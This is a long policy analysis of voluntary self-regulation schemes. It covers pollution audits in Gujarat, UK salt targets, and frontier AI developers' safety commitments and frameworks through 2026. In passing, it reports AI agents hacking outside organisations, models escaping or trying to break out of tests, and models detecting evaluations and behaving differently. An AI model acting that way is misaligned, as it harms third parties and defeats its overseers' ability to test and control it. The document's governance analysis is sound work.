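Outside checks did much better in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors measured pollution directly and a bad report could lead to a penalty. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year trial, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator. The pollution limits were legally binding, and the regulator enforced them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

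In 1996, a court ordered plants with high pollution potential to have a private auditor measure their pollution three times a year. As safeguards, an audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so it could shop around for a lenient one. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Plants paid about 24,000 on average, so some auditors were probably making up readings.

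The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers changed the rules in four ways for a randomly chosen half. They assigned auditors at random, so a plant could no longer choose its own. They paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges remeasured a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

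The researchers also re-measured pollution at plants that still chose their own auditors, to check how honest the old system was. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the researchers found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, which suggests that the incentives changed their behaviour.

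Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary between plants). If readings followed a bell curve, that cut would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the reformed half got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. Without the second measurements, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring an auditor business.

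Gujarat already had penalties but lacked reliable information, so better information changed what plants did. Responsible Care had no limit on emissions and no credible penalty that an auditor's report could trigger. That contrast probably explains much of the difference in results, although the trial also stopped plants from choosing and paying their own auditors, a conflict of interest that is common in voluntary certification. Duflo and colleagues note that firms seeking ISO 14001 certification also choose and pay their auditors.

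### Salt in British food

Britain's campaign to reduce salt in food had two successive versions, both voluntary for food companies, so it is useful for judging whether measurable targets and an active public sponsor make a difference.

The Food Standards Agency, a public body that worked at arm's length from ministers, ran the first version of the salt reduction scheme. In 2003 it set out to cut the average person's salt intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 grams by 2010. According to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"*, it consulted the industry and in 2006 published targets for 85 types of food. It used a databank to track the salt in products and national surveys of urine samples to measure the salt people ate. The surveys didn't depend on companies' own reports.

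The agency also had outside help. *Multisectoral action to address noncommunicable diseases* describes the role of Consensus Action on Salt and Health, a campaign group that 22 experts formed in 1996 after the government rejected recommendations to reduce salt. The group promoted the programme alongside the agency, and ministers repeatedly threatened to legislate if companies didn't cooperate.

Between 2004 and 2011, salt fell by 57 per cent in breakfast cereals and by 25 per cent in sweet biscuits. *Impacts of a National Strategy to Reduce Population Salt Intake in England* (Millett, Laverty and colleagues, 2012) found that average daily salt intake fell by about 0.175 grams each year from 2003 to 2007. The agency was also running a public education campaign, so we can't attribute the whole fall in intake to food companies.

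In 2011 the government replaced this arrangement with the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies chose from a list of pledges. Companies kept the agency's salt targets for 2012 but set later ones themselves. They reported their own progress to the health department, sometimes only as a written update without figures. According to the RSPB's review, several organisations, including the British Medical Association and the British Heart Foundation, refused to take part because they found the pledges too vague.

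Anthony Laverty and colleagues used urine surveys to compare the two periods:

| Average yearly fall in daily salt intake | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2010, under the agency | 0.20 g | 0.12 g |
| 2011–2014, under the Responsibility Deal | 0.11 g | 0.07 g |

Over three years, the slower decline left men eating about a quarter of a gram more salt a day than they would have if the earlier trend had continued. Although that is a small amount for one person, Laverty and colleagues estimated that the slowdown led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer in England by 2018.

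The slowdown may have had other causes. One expert, commenting on the study on the Science Media Centre's website, pointed out that many people dislike unsalted food and that salt helps preserve it. Companies may have made the easy cuts first and then struggled to go further under any policy. When Laverty and colleagues assumed that progress would have slowed somewhat anyway, their estimate of extra cardiovascular cases fell to 6,100. The later trend rests on only two surveys, in 2011 and 2014, and the study had no comparison country.

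Even the more successful version fell well short of its goal. *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets* cites a fall in salt intake of 1.0 gram a day between 2000 and 2018, but the agency had wanted a cut of 3.5 grams a day by 2010.

The comparison supports a combination of conditions more than any single one. In 2011 the government changed who set the targets and who checked progress, and it stopped threatening companies with a law. Targets alone probably weren't enough, since the agency's targets were still in place when the second period began. The main difference seems to have been whether someone outside the industry set the targets and kept pressing companies to meet them.

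### What gives firms a reason to comply

A private benefit can make a scheme work even without outside checks. That may explain why Responsible Care reduced accidents, as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found, but did not reduce pollution in the years before certification. The 33/50 programme plants that Vidovic and Khanna studied fit the same pattern, since they had no private reward for taking part.

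For a scheme to work, its benefits have to go to the firms that comply. Barnett and King found that Responsible Care reduced the harm that one company's accident did to the others, so even members that did nothing gained. A shared benefit like this can persuade an industry to found a scheme, but it gives each member little reason to comply.

The evidence on whether firms stay in a scheme because leaving would hurt them comes from a few very different cases. A utility that left INPO would probably lose its insurance, and none has left. American banks could leave their alliance without any clear harm to their share prices, and they left within weeks of each other. Firms may also avoid joining a scheme if leaving it would hurt them. INPO avoided that problem because utilities needed the insurance anyway.

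The threat of legislation can also put pressure on firms that leave a scheme or never join, but the threat has to continue after firms sign up, as it did during the first salt programme.

### How far one condition can replace another

The table shows how strong the evidence is that each condition changes what firms do. No condition is rated "strong", because no randomised trial has tested any of them in a scheme that firms were free to ignore.

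| Condition | Best evidence | Strength | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable goal | Salt targets; the UK governance code's pension provision | Moderate | Expert inspectors who can judge quality, as at INPO |
| Public data | Climate targets that firms dropped unnoticed | Weak to moderate | Private data, if an insurer, regulator or group of peers acts on it |
| Independent check | The Gujarat trial; Responsible Care after 2005 | Moderate if penalties exist, weak otherwise | Figures that firms must report by law |
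| Cost of exit | INPO; the banking alliance | Weak | A threat of law that also covers firms that leave |
| Credible threat | The survey of 161 schemes; salt before and after 2011 | Moderate | A large private benefit, or an insurer or customer that firms can't do without |
| Private benefit | Responsible Care's different results on accidents and pollution | Moderate | A credible threat, or a tax rebate like Denmark's |

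Measurable goals, public data and independent checks help outsiders tell whether a firm has complied. Harm from leaving the scheme, a credible threat and a private benefit give the firm a reason to comply. One condition can often replace another that serves the same purpose. For example, INPO relies on expert judgement instead of checklists, and shows its grades to chief executives and the insurer instead of the public.

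Regulators usually need both reliable information about firms and a way to make them comply. The SEC's staff saw the danger at Bear Stearns but couldn't order the bank to raise capital. Gujarat's regulator had the power to close plants, but it couldn't trust the readings. The main exception is when complying brings the firm a benefit it can see for itself, such as fewer accidents.

McCarthy and Morling advise against voluntary schemes where success depends on nearly every firm complying, or where the harm could be irreversible or is poorly understood. INPO is a partial exception, but an insurer and a regulator backed it.

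## How AI developers have kept their voluntary commitments

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, made their first joint safety promises in 2023. Unlike the nuclear utilities, they had no insurer or specialist regulator pressing them at the time. The promises came three years before the White House accord of September 2026, so outsiders have had time to check what the companies did.

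### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour (red-teaming)
- share information about risks
- protect their model weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
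- help people recognise AI-generated images and sound
- publish what their models can and can't do
- research harms to society
- use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House didn't set up any way to monitor them, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to monitor compliance from outside. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. Two of them independently scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled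 the rest with their co-authors.

OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. The average was 53 per cent. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Results varied a lot between indicators:

| What the company had to show | Companies that did, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
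| It reports which uses its models are unsuitable for | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Its red-teaming covers every risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| It helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but the lower figure fits the scores it reports for individual companies.)

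These scores measure disclosure, so a company with a low score may still have behaved well. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that guards its model weights well has a reason not to describe how, because the description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that for each of the three indicators on weight security, at least one company met it, so the others could probably have revealed more.

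High scores can also mislead. The average score for identifying AI-generated images and sound was 92 per cent, partly because companies that make no such models got full marks. Meta got credit for protecting children because it has partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Some commitments were worded so vaguely that the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. The scores therefore measure formal compliance more closely than substantive compliance.

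The study also can't show what the commitments caused. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. The companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. Companies would also presumably advertise what their models can do even if they hadn't promised the White House to report it.

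### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies made more demanding promises at a summit in Seoul. They included nine of the White House signatories, along with companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025.

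A frontier safety framework is a developer's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under the Seoul text, a company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, to explain how it would stay below them, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't.

That is a strong promise, but each company sets its own thresholds. A company may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons. This resembles "comply or explain", except that no listing rule penalises a company for failing to explain.

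*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two were Magic and Nvidia. The six original signatories not on the list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so those frameworks did not result from the commitments.

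Most of the frameworks work roughly like OpenAI's. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development.

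METR counted how many of the twelve frameworks contained each common element:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
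| Testing designed to reveal a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve frameworks describe how the company can change them, but four set no conditions for halting development, although the Seoul text called for them. The count is also a poor measure of how firm each element is. For example, the framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". Several developers have revised their frameworks since METR's survey, and some revisions removed promises that the survey had counted.

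### Late promises and adjusted standards

Some companies were slow to do what they had promised. At the earlier Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four big developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access by late April 2024. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

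Google released an early version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a model card, the document where a developer reports its safety tests. Google published one about three weeks later. It said the first release had been experimental. But members of the public could already use the model, and a safety report is most useful to them before they do.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported four ways it had fallen short (Anthropic, 2026). In one case, it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said the delay had improved the tests and judged that none of the lapses had put safety at much risk. It then extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush.

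Three days hardly matter, and six months may well be a better interval. But the episode shows a weakness of standards that firms write for themselves. A company can deal with a breach by changing the rule, and outsiders then have to judge whether it learned something or just made compliance easier.

It was harder to judge whether Anthropic kept its commitments in May 2025, when it was about to apply its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, for the first time. That month, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. The earlier standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state.

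Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting help with weapons, which was more likely to result from people bypassing a model's safeguards than from an employee stealing the model. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just as the stricter standard was about to become burdensome.

### OpenAI's revised framework

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that under the first version, OpenAI said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Version 2 allows OpenAI to release a model with high-risk capabilities once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the first version also measured risk after safeguards. Under both versions, OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

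OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as focusing more sharply on the most important risks and setting stronger requirements for what counts as minimizing them. According to Fortune, several safety experts praised the clearer risk categories and the greater attention to models that might replicate themselves or evade safeguards, while others were concerned.

In one disputed change, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale. It said this risk didn't meet its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi doubted this in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointing out that the highest threshold in the framework's first version described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model could surely cause severe harm, however ordinary propaganda is best handled.

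OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI can do this only if overall risk doesn't increase. But OpenAI itself would have to estimate how much risk its rival had already created.

The framework still affects what OpenAI does. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Under version 2, OpenAI therefore needed safeguards while it was still developing the model. Without a written threshold, it could more easily have kept quiet until the release. However, the announcement doesn't show whether the safeguards were adequate, and announcing that a model is exceptionally capable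 is also good publicity.

### Anthropic drops its unconditional promise to pause

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing and releasing models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Versions before 3.0 allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones, but until it did so, the promise applied regardless of what rivals were doing.

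In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that Anthropic "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone. Most of the remaining promises to delay depend on competitors, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out:

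| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads in building highly capable models | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models clearly have strong safety measures | To match their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
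| Anything else | To strongly consider a pause |

Here, "highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

The last row probably covers the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one serious competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

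Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower laboratory trials hadn't shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

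Anthropic also argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. Whether it would depends on how rivals respond. Suppose, for illustration, that four developers each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, about four points in total. If one pauses and the others carry on unchanged, the total falls to three. But if its customers and researchers move to less careful rivals, and each rival's risk rises to 1.5 points, the total rises to 4.5. There is little evidence on how rivals would respond, because Anthropic changed the promise before it had to keep it.

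In Dawson and Segerson's model, a few firms can make up for the free riders because one firm's extra cuts offset another's emissions. That doesn't work if a single careless developer can cause a catastrophe. McCarthy and Morling advise against voluntary schemes that need nearly every firm to comply, and their advice seems to apply here. Anthropic concludes in its policy that outside bodies should probably govern all frontier developers.

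Anthropic was more open about the change than most of the firms that dropped climate targets. It announced the rewrite, gave its reasons, and kept the old versions and a log of changes online. It also argued that the policy had worked in some respects. To meet ASL-3, it had built increasingly accurate filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and other companies had adopted similar ones. This is Anthropic's own assessment, but building the filters was at least a change in conduct.

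Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish more. It now reports on the risks of its models every three to six months and grades itself on public safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". By April 2026 it had met two of these goals. One was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects, which it then replaced with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

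An outside party will also check about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. That review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could have the same weakness as Responsible Care's certification.

Anthropic's external reviews of its risk reports could be more useful, because the reviewers see nearly everything and publish their disagreements. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors before the trial there. But a trust that helps oversee the company must approve the choice, and reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. A review is required only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information outsiders would need to judge the risk.

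### The AI Safety Index

The broadest independent grading of 2026 so far is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. They relied mainly on public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

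The experts graded safety frameworks separately. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the best grade was a B-, and two companies received an F. The experts complained that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. At OpenAI, senior managers could overrule the internal group that advises on safety. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear who could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release.

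Two of the companies that signed at Seoul, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu), still hadn't published a full framework 16 months after the deadline.

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some cited what competitors might do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", which overstates what the published policies allow. OpenAI's policy still rules out releasing a high-risk model without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic's requires the company to explain why a model's benefits justify its risks.

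The grades call for some caution. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the panellists share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalised companies that publish their models' weights, because those companies' customers add their own safety controls. The experts also graded companies against an absolute standard of safety, so a company could keep every promise and still get a poor grade. The retreat from pause pledges is the better-supported finding, since readers can compare the old and new texts.

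### California makes developers follow their own frameworks

The index also found that five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. So developers were improving documents the law would soon require while weakening their promises to pause, which it didn't require. This fits the threat explanation, though competition between developers could also explain the weaker promises.

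California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes, among other things, its thresholds for catastrophic risk. The developer still decides most of what the framework contains, but it can now face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for not following it. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

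A developer may respond by promising less, so that it has fewer promises to break. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead written separate documents to address the law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). It kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

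There are good reasons for this, since the legal definitions differ from the companies' own. But it probably also makes it easier for a company to argue that its more ambitious promises are still voluntary and that it can change them without breaking the law.

SB 53 is weaker than its supporters wanted. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the new one too. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't apply. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called its narrower scope a mistake.

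California is still working out how to apply SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues (2026) listed basic questions that remained in November 2026, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. They see the law mainly as a way to collect evidence for later laws. On that view, its success depends on whether officials can check what companies tell them, and they think California needs to get better at this.

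### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they meet those duties. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance by other means. Signatories get more legal certainty and less paperwork, a private benefit like those the more successful environmental schemes offered.

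OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Meta still had to comply with the Act but could choose how.

Much of the code concerns how companies manage risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must make specific people responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking its risks. It must also give them enough money, staff and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". An inspector can confirm that someone holds each job, but judging whether the culture is healthy is much harder. The document includes a detailed checklist for dividing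 these responsibilities. Black's work on financial rules would predict this, since firms that face enforcement tend to want more precise instructions.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, a much larger penalty than California's. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

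The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then. The office now expected companies to have their documents ready and either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Providers of the riskiest models had to answer extra questions.

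By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

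## How far the findings carry over to frontier AI developers

Most of the evidence on voluntary schemes comes from chemical plants, banks and listed companies. AI developers differ from all of these, so the findings may not apply to them. Writers on AI governance also disagree about how much voluntary commitments can achieve, in large part because they disagree about what governments will do next.

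### What voluntary commitments could lead to

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford treats such commitments as an early stage of ordinary regulation. In aviation, airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and those practices later became the basis of federal rules. AI could follow the same path, in which a company writes its own policy, governments and companies agree on broad goals, companies work out how to meet them, and a legislature then makes the successful practices compulsory. Trying a practice first also helps legislators avoid bad rules. As a warning, Wildeford cites an American environmental law under which a full review can take more than four years, even for a clean energy project.

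Events have partly followed this path since Wildeford wrote in February 2025, when companies were publishing the frameworks they had promised in Seoul. That September, California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to write a framework and follow it. But developers have since weakened their promises to pause, so the practices that become law may be the ones that burden companies least.

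A voluntary commitment can also hinder legislation. When the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from AI labs in July 2023, Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* said it was unclear whether they would help or block regulation. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* takes Wildeford's view from the industry's side, listing such commitments among the building blocks of a national safety framework.

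Schuett and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, also expect regulation to develop in stages, but they would have legal requirements from the start. They recommend that governments first require developers to follow broad safety principles, closely monitor how they do so, and quickly build regulators' expertise. More specific rules would follow as knowledge grows. They favor starting with principles because the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are immature, and developers are best placed to improve them. These are good reasons to set goals and let developers choose how to meet them, but they don't support making the goals voluntary.

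Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, is much more critical of voluntary commitments. Rost rated six ways of governing powerful technology, five of them for AI, on six tests from political theory. Developers' voluntary commitments did worst, failing four tests, including accountability. The accountability test requires that outsiders can see what a company does, and that a competent body can make the company justify its conduct and can impose consequences. The US medical device regulator meets all three conditions because it reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, uses advisory committees that meet in public, and can order recalls. AI developers chose what to disclose, didn't have to justify their safety decisions to anyone, and faced no penalty for poor ones.

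Rost made all the ratings alone and accepts that other analysts might disagree on borderline cases. The voluntary commitments were the weakest arrangement in the sample and also covered the most capable AI systems, so the comparison can't show which of the two explains the failures. The paper came out in April 2026, five months before the White House accord added outside auditors.

Wildeford shares many of these worries. After staff protests in 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped the promise in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. Wildeford concludes that voluntary commitments will probably have to become law. The main remaining dispute is whether making such commitments first speeds up legislation by showing that a practice is workable, or delays it by making it look unnecessary.

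### How AI differs from the industries studied

The small number of frontier developers should help a voluntary scheme. Six companies signed the 2026 accord, whereas Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied more than 1,500 chemical firms. Six chief executives can meet in one room, as the heads of the 26 nuclear utilities did, and each can follow fairly closely what the others are doing. But each absence also matters more in a small group, and Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers didn't sign.

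AI developers partly share a reputation. Duball traces the industry's latest push for safety to an OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). As with Responsible Care, a shared reputation gives companies a stronger reason to set up a scheme than to comply with it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that each developer has its own reputation among the people it wants to hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". If he is right, researchers can do what club theory expects of customers, and they know far more about AI than most customers know about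 paint factories. But the evidence is a chief executive's account of private conversations, and it reflects well on his own company.

The lack of compulsory public data counts against voluntary schemes. Researchers could test Responsible Care because they had toxic-release figures, but no law makes AI developers publish comparable figures, such as how often their models try to break out of a test. Some failures become known anyway because they have victims, as when a model hacks another company, but a near miss inside a developer's own systems may have no outside witness. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says that the Trump administration's AI task force has told developers to report incidents. Reports to the government would help officials, but others could use them to compare companies only if someone published them.

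Even with better reporting, safety is harder to measure than pollution. Rost contrasts AI with nuclear safeguards, under which inspectors can count centrifuges and test for traces of fissile material. An AI test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Models can also detect when they are being tested, with up to 80 per cent accuracy in one study Rost cites, and may then behave differently. This is a strong reason to doubt that the better results elsewhere will carry over, because the Gujarat audits and the first salt programme both depended on physical measurements.

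INPO relied on expert inspectors, most of them from other utilities, instead of a simple measure. AI developers would be reluctant to let a competitor's staff study their methods, so they would need to find expert inspectors elsewhere.

Competition is the other big difference from nuclear power. Most American utilities in 1979 were local monopolies, so a utility that closed a reactor for repairs didn't lose customers to a rival. AI developers compete directly, and Wildeford calls their position a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if everyone were careful, but each can gain by cutting corners while the others are careful. Foreign exchange dealers also compete directly and still signed a code, but it mainly covers fair treatment of customers and includes no commitment to do less business. So competition probably undermines promises to delay a model more than promises to test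 it.

Antitrust law makes it harder to solve this problem by agreement. Ee and O'Brien note earlier concerns that it might limit cooperation on safety, and thought the White House's support in 2023 for sharing information might ease them. Developers can share test methods with fairly little legal risk. An agreement to postpone their next models, however, would withhold products from customers, which is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. The banks' climate alliance suggests that even a doubtful antitrust claim can make companies nervous, and White House support wouldn't necessarily stop a state attorney-general or a private plaintiff from suing. The legal risk is a reason against joint restraint, but it doesn't affect a company that decides to wait on its own.

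Irreversible harm raises a different problem, because it makes the failure of a voluntary scheme worse without making the scheme less effective. Wildeford gives the example of a dam in Pennsylvania that collapsed in 1911, killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. Industries often learn from such failures, but they can't if the first one is a global catastrophe. The survey of 161 schemes advises against voluntary action for irreversible harms, and this is the strongest argument against relying on voluntary schemes here. The advice applies less clearly to the hacking incidents of 2026, which caused damage that the victims could repair.

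The speed of change in AI weakens the comparison with aviation in particular. Airlines and regulators had decades to turn good practice into rules, and Wildeford doubts there will be as much time with AI. Fast change also means that detailed rules may be out of date by the time they take effect, which favours binding goals of the kind Schuett and colleagues propose.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. In December the White House listed SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, in place of xAI. Three of the six had recently disclosed that their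 models had reached outside systems during tests.

The two-page accord contains four commitments, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length. The accord gave no dates. The companies agreed on the first dates with the task force in early December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

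| Commitment | First deadlines |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that stop models hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
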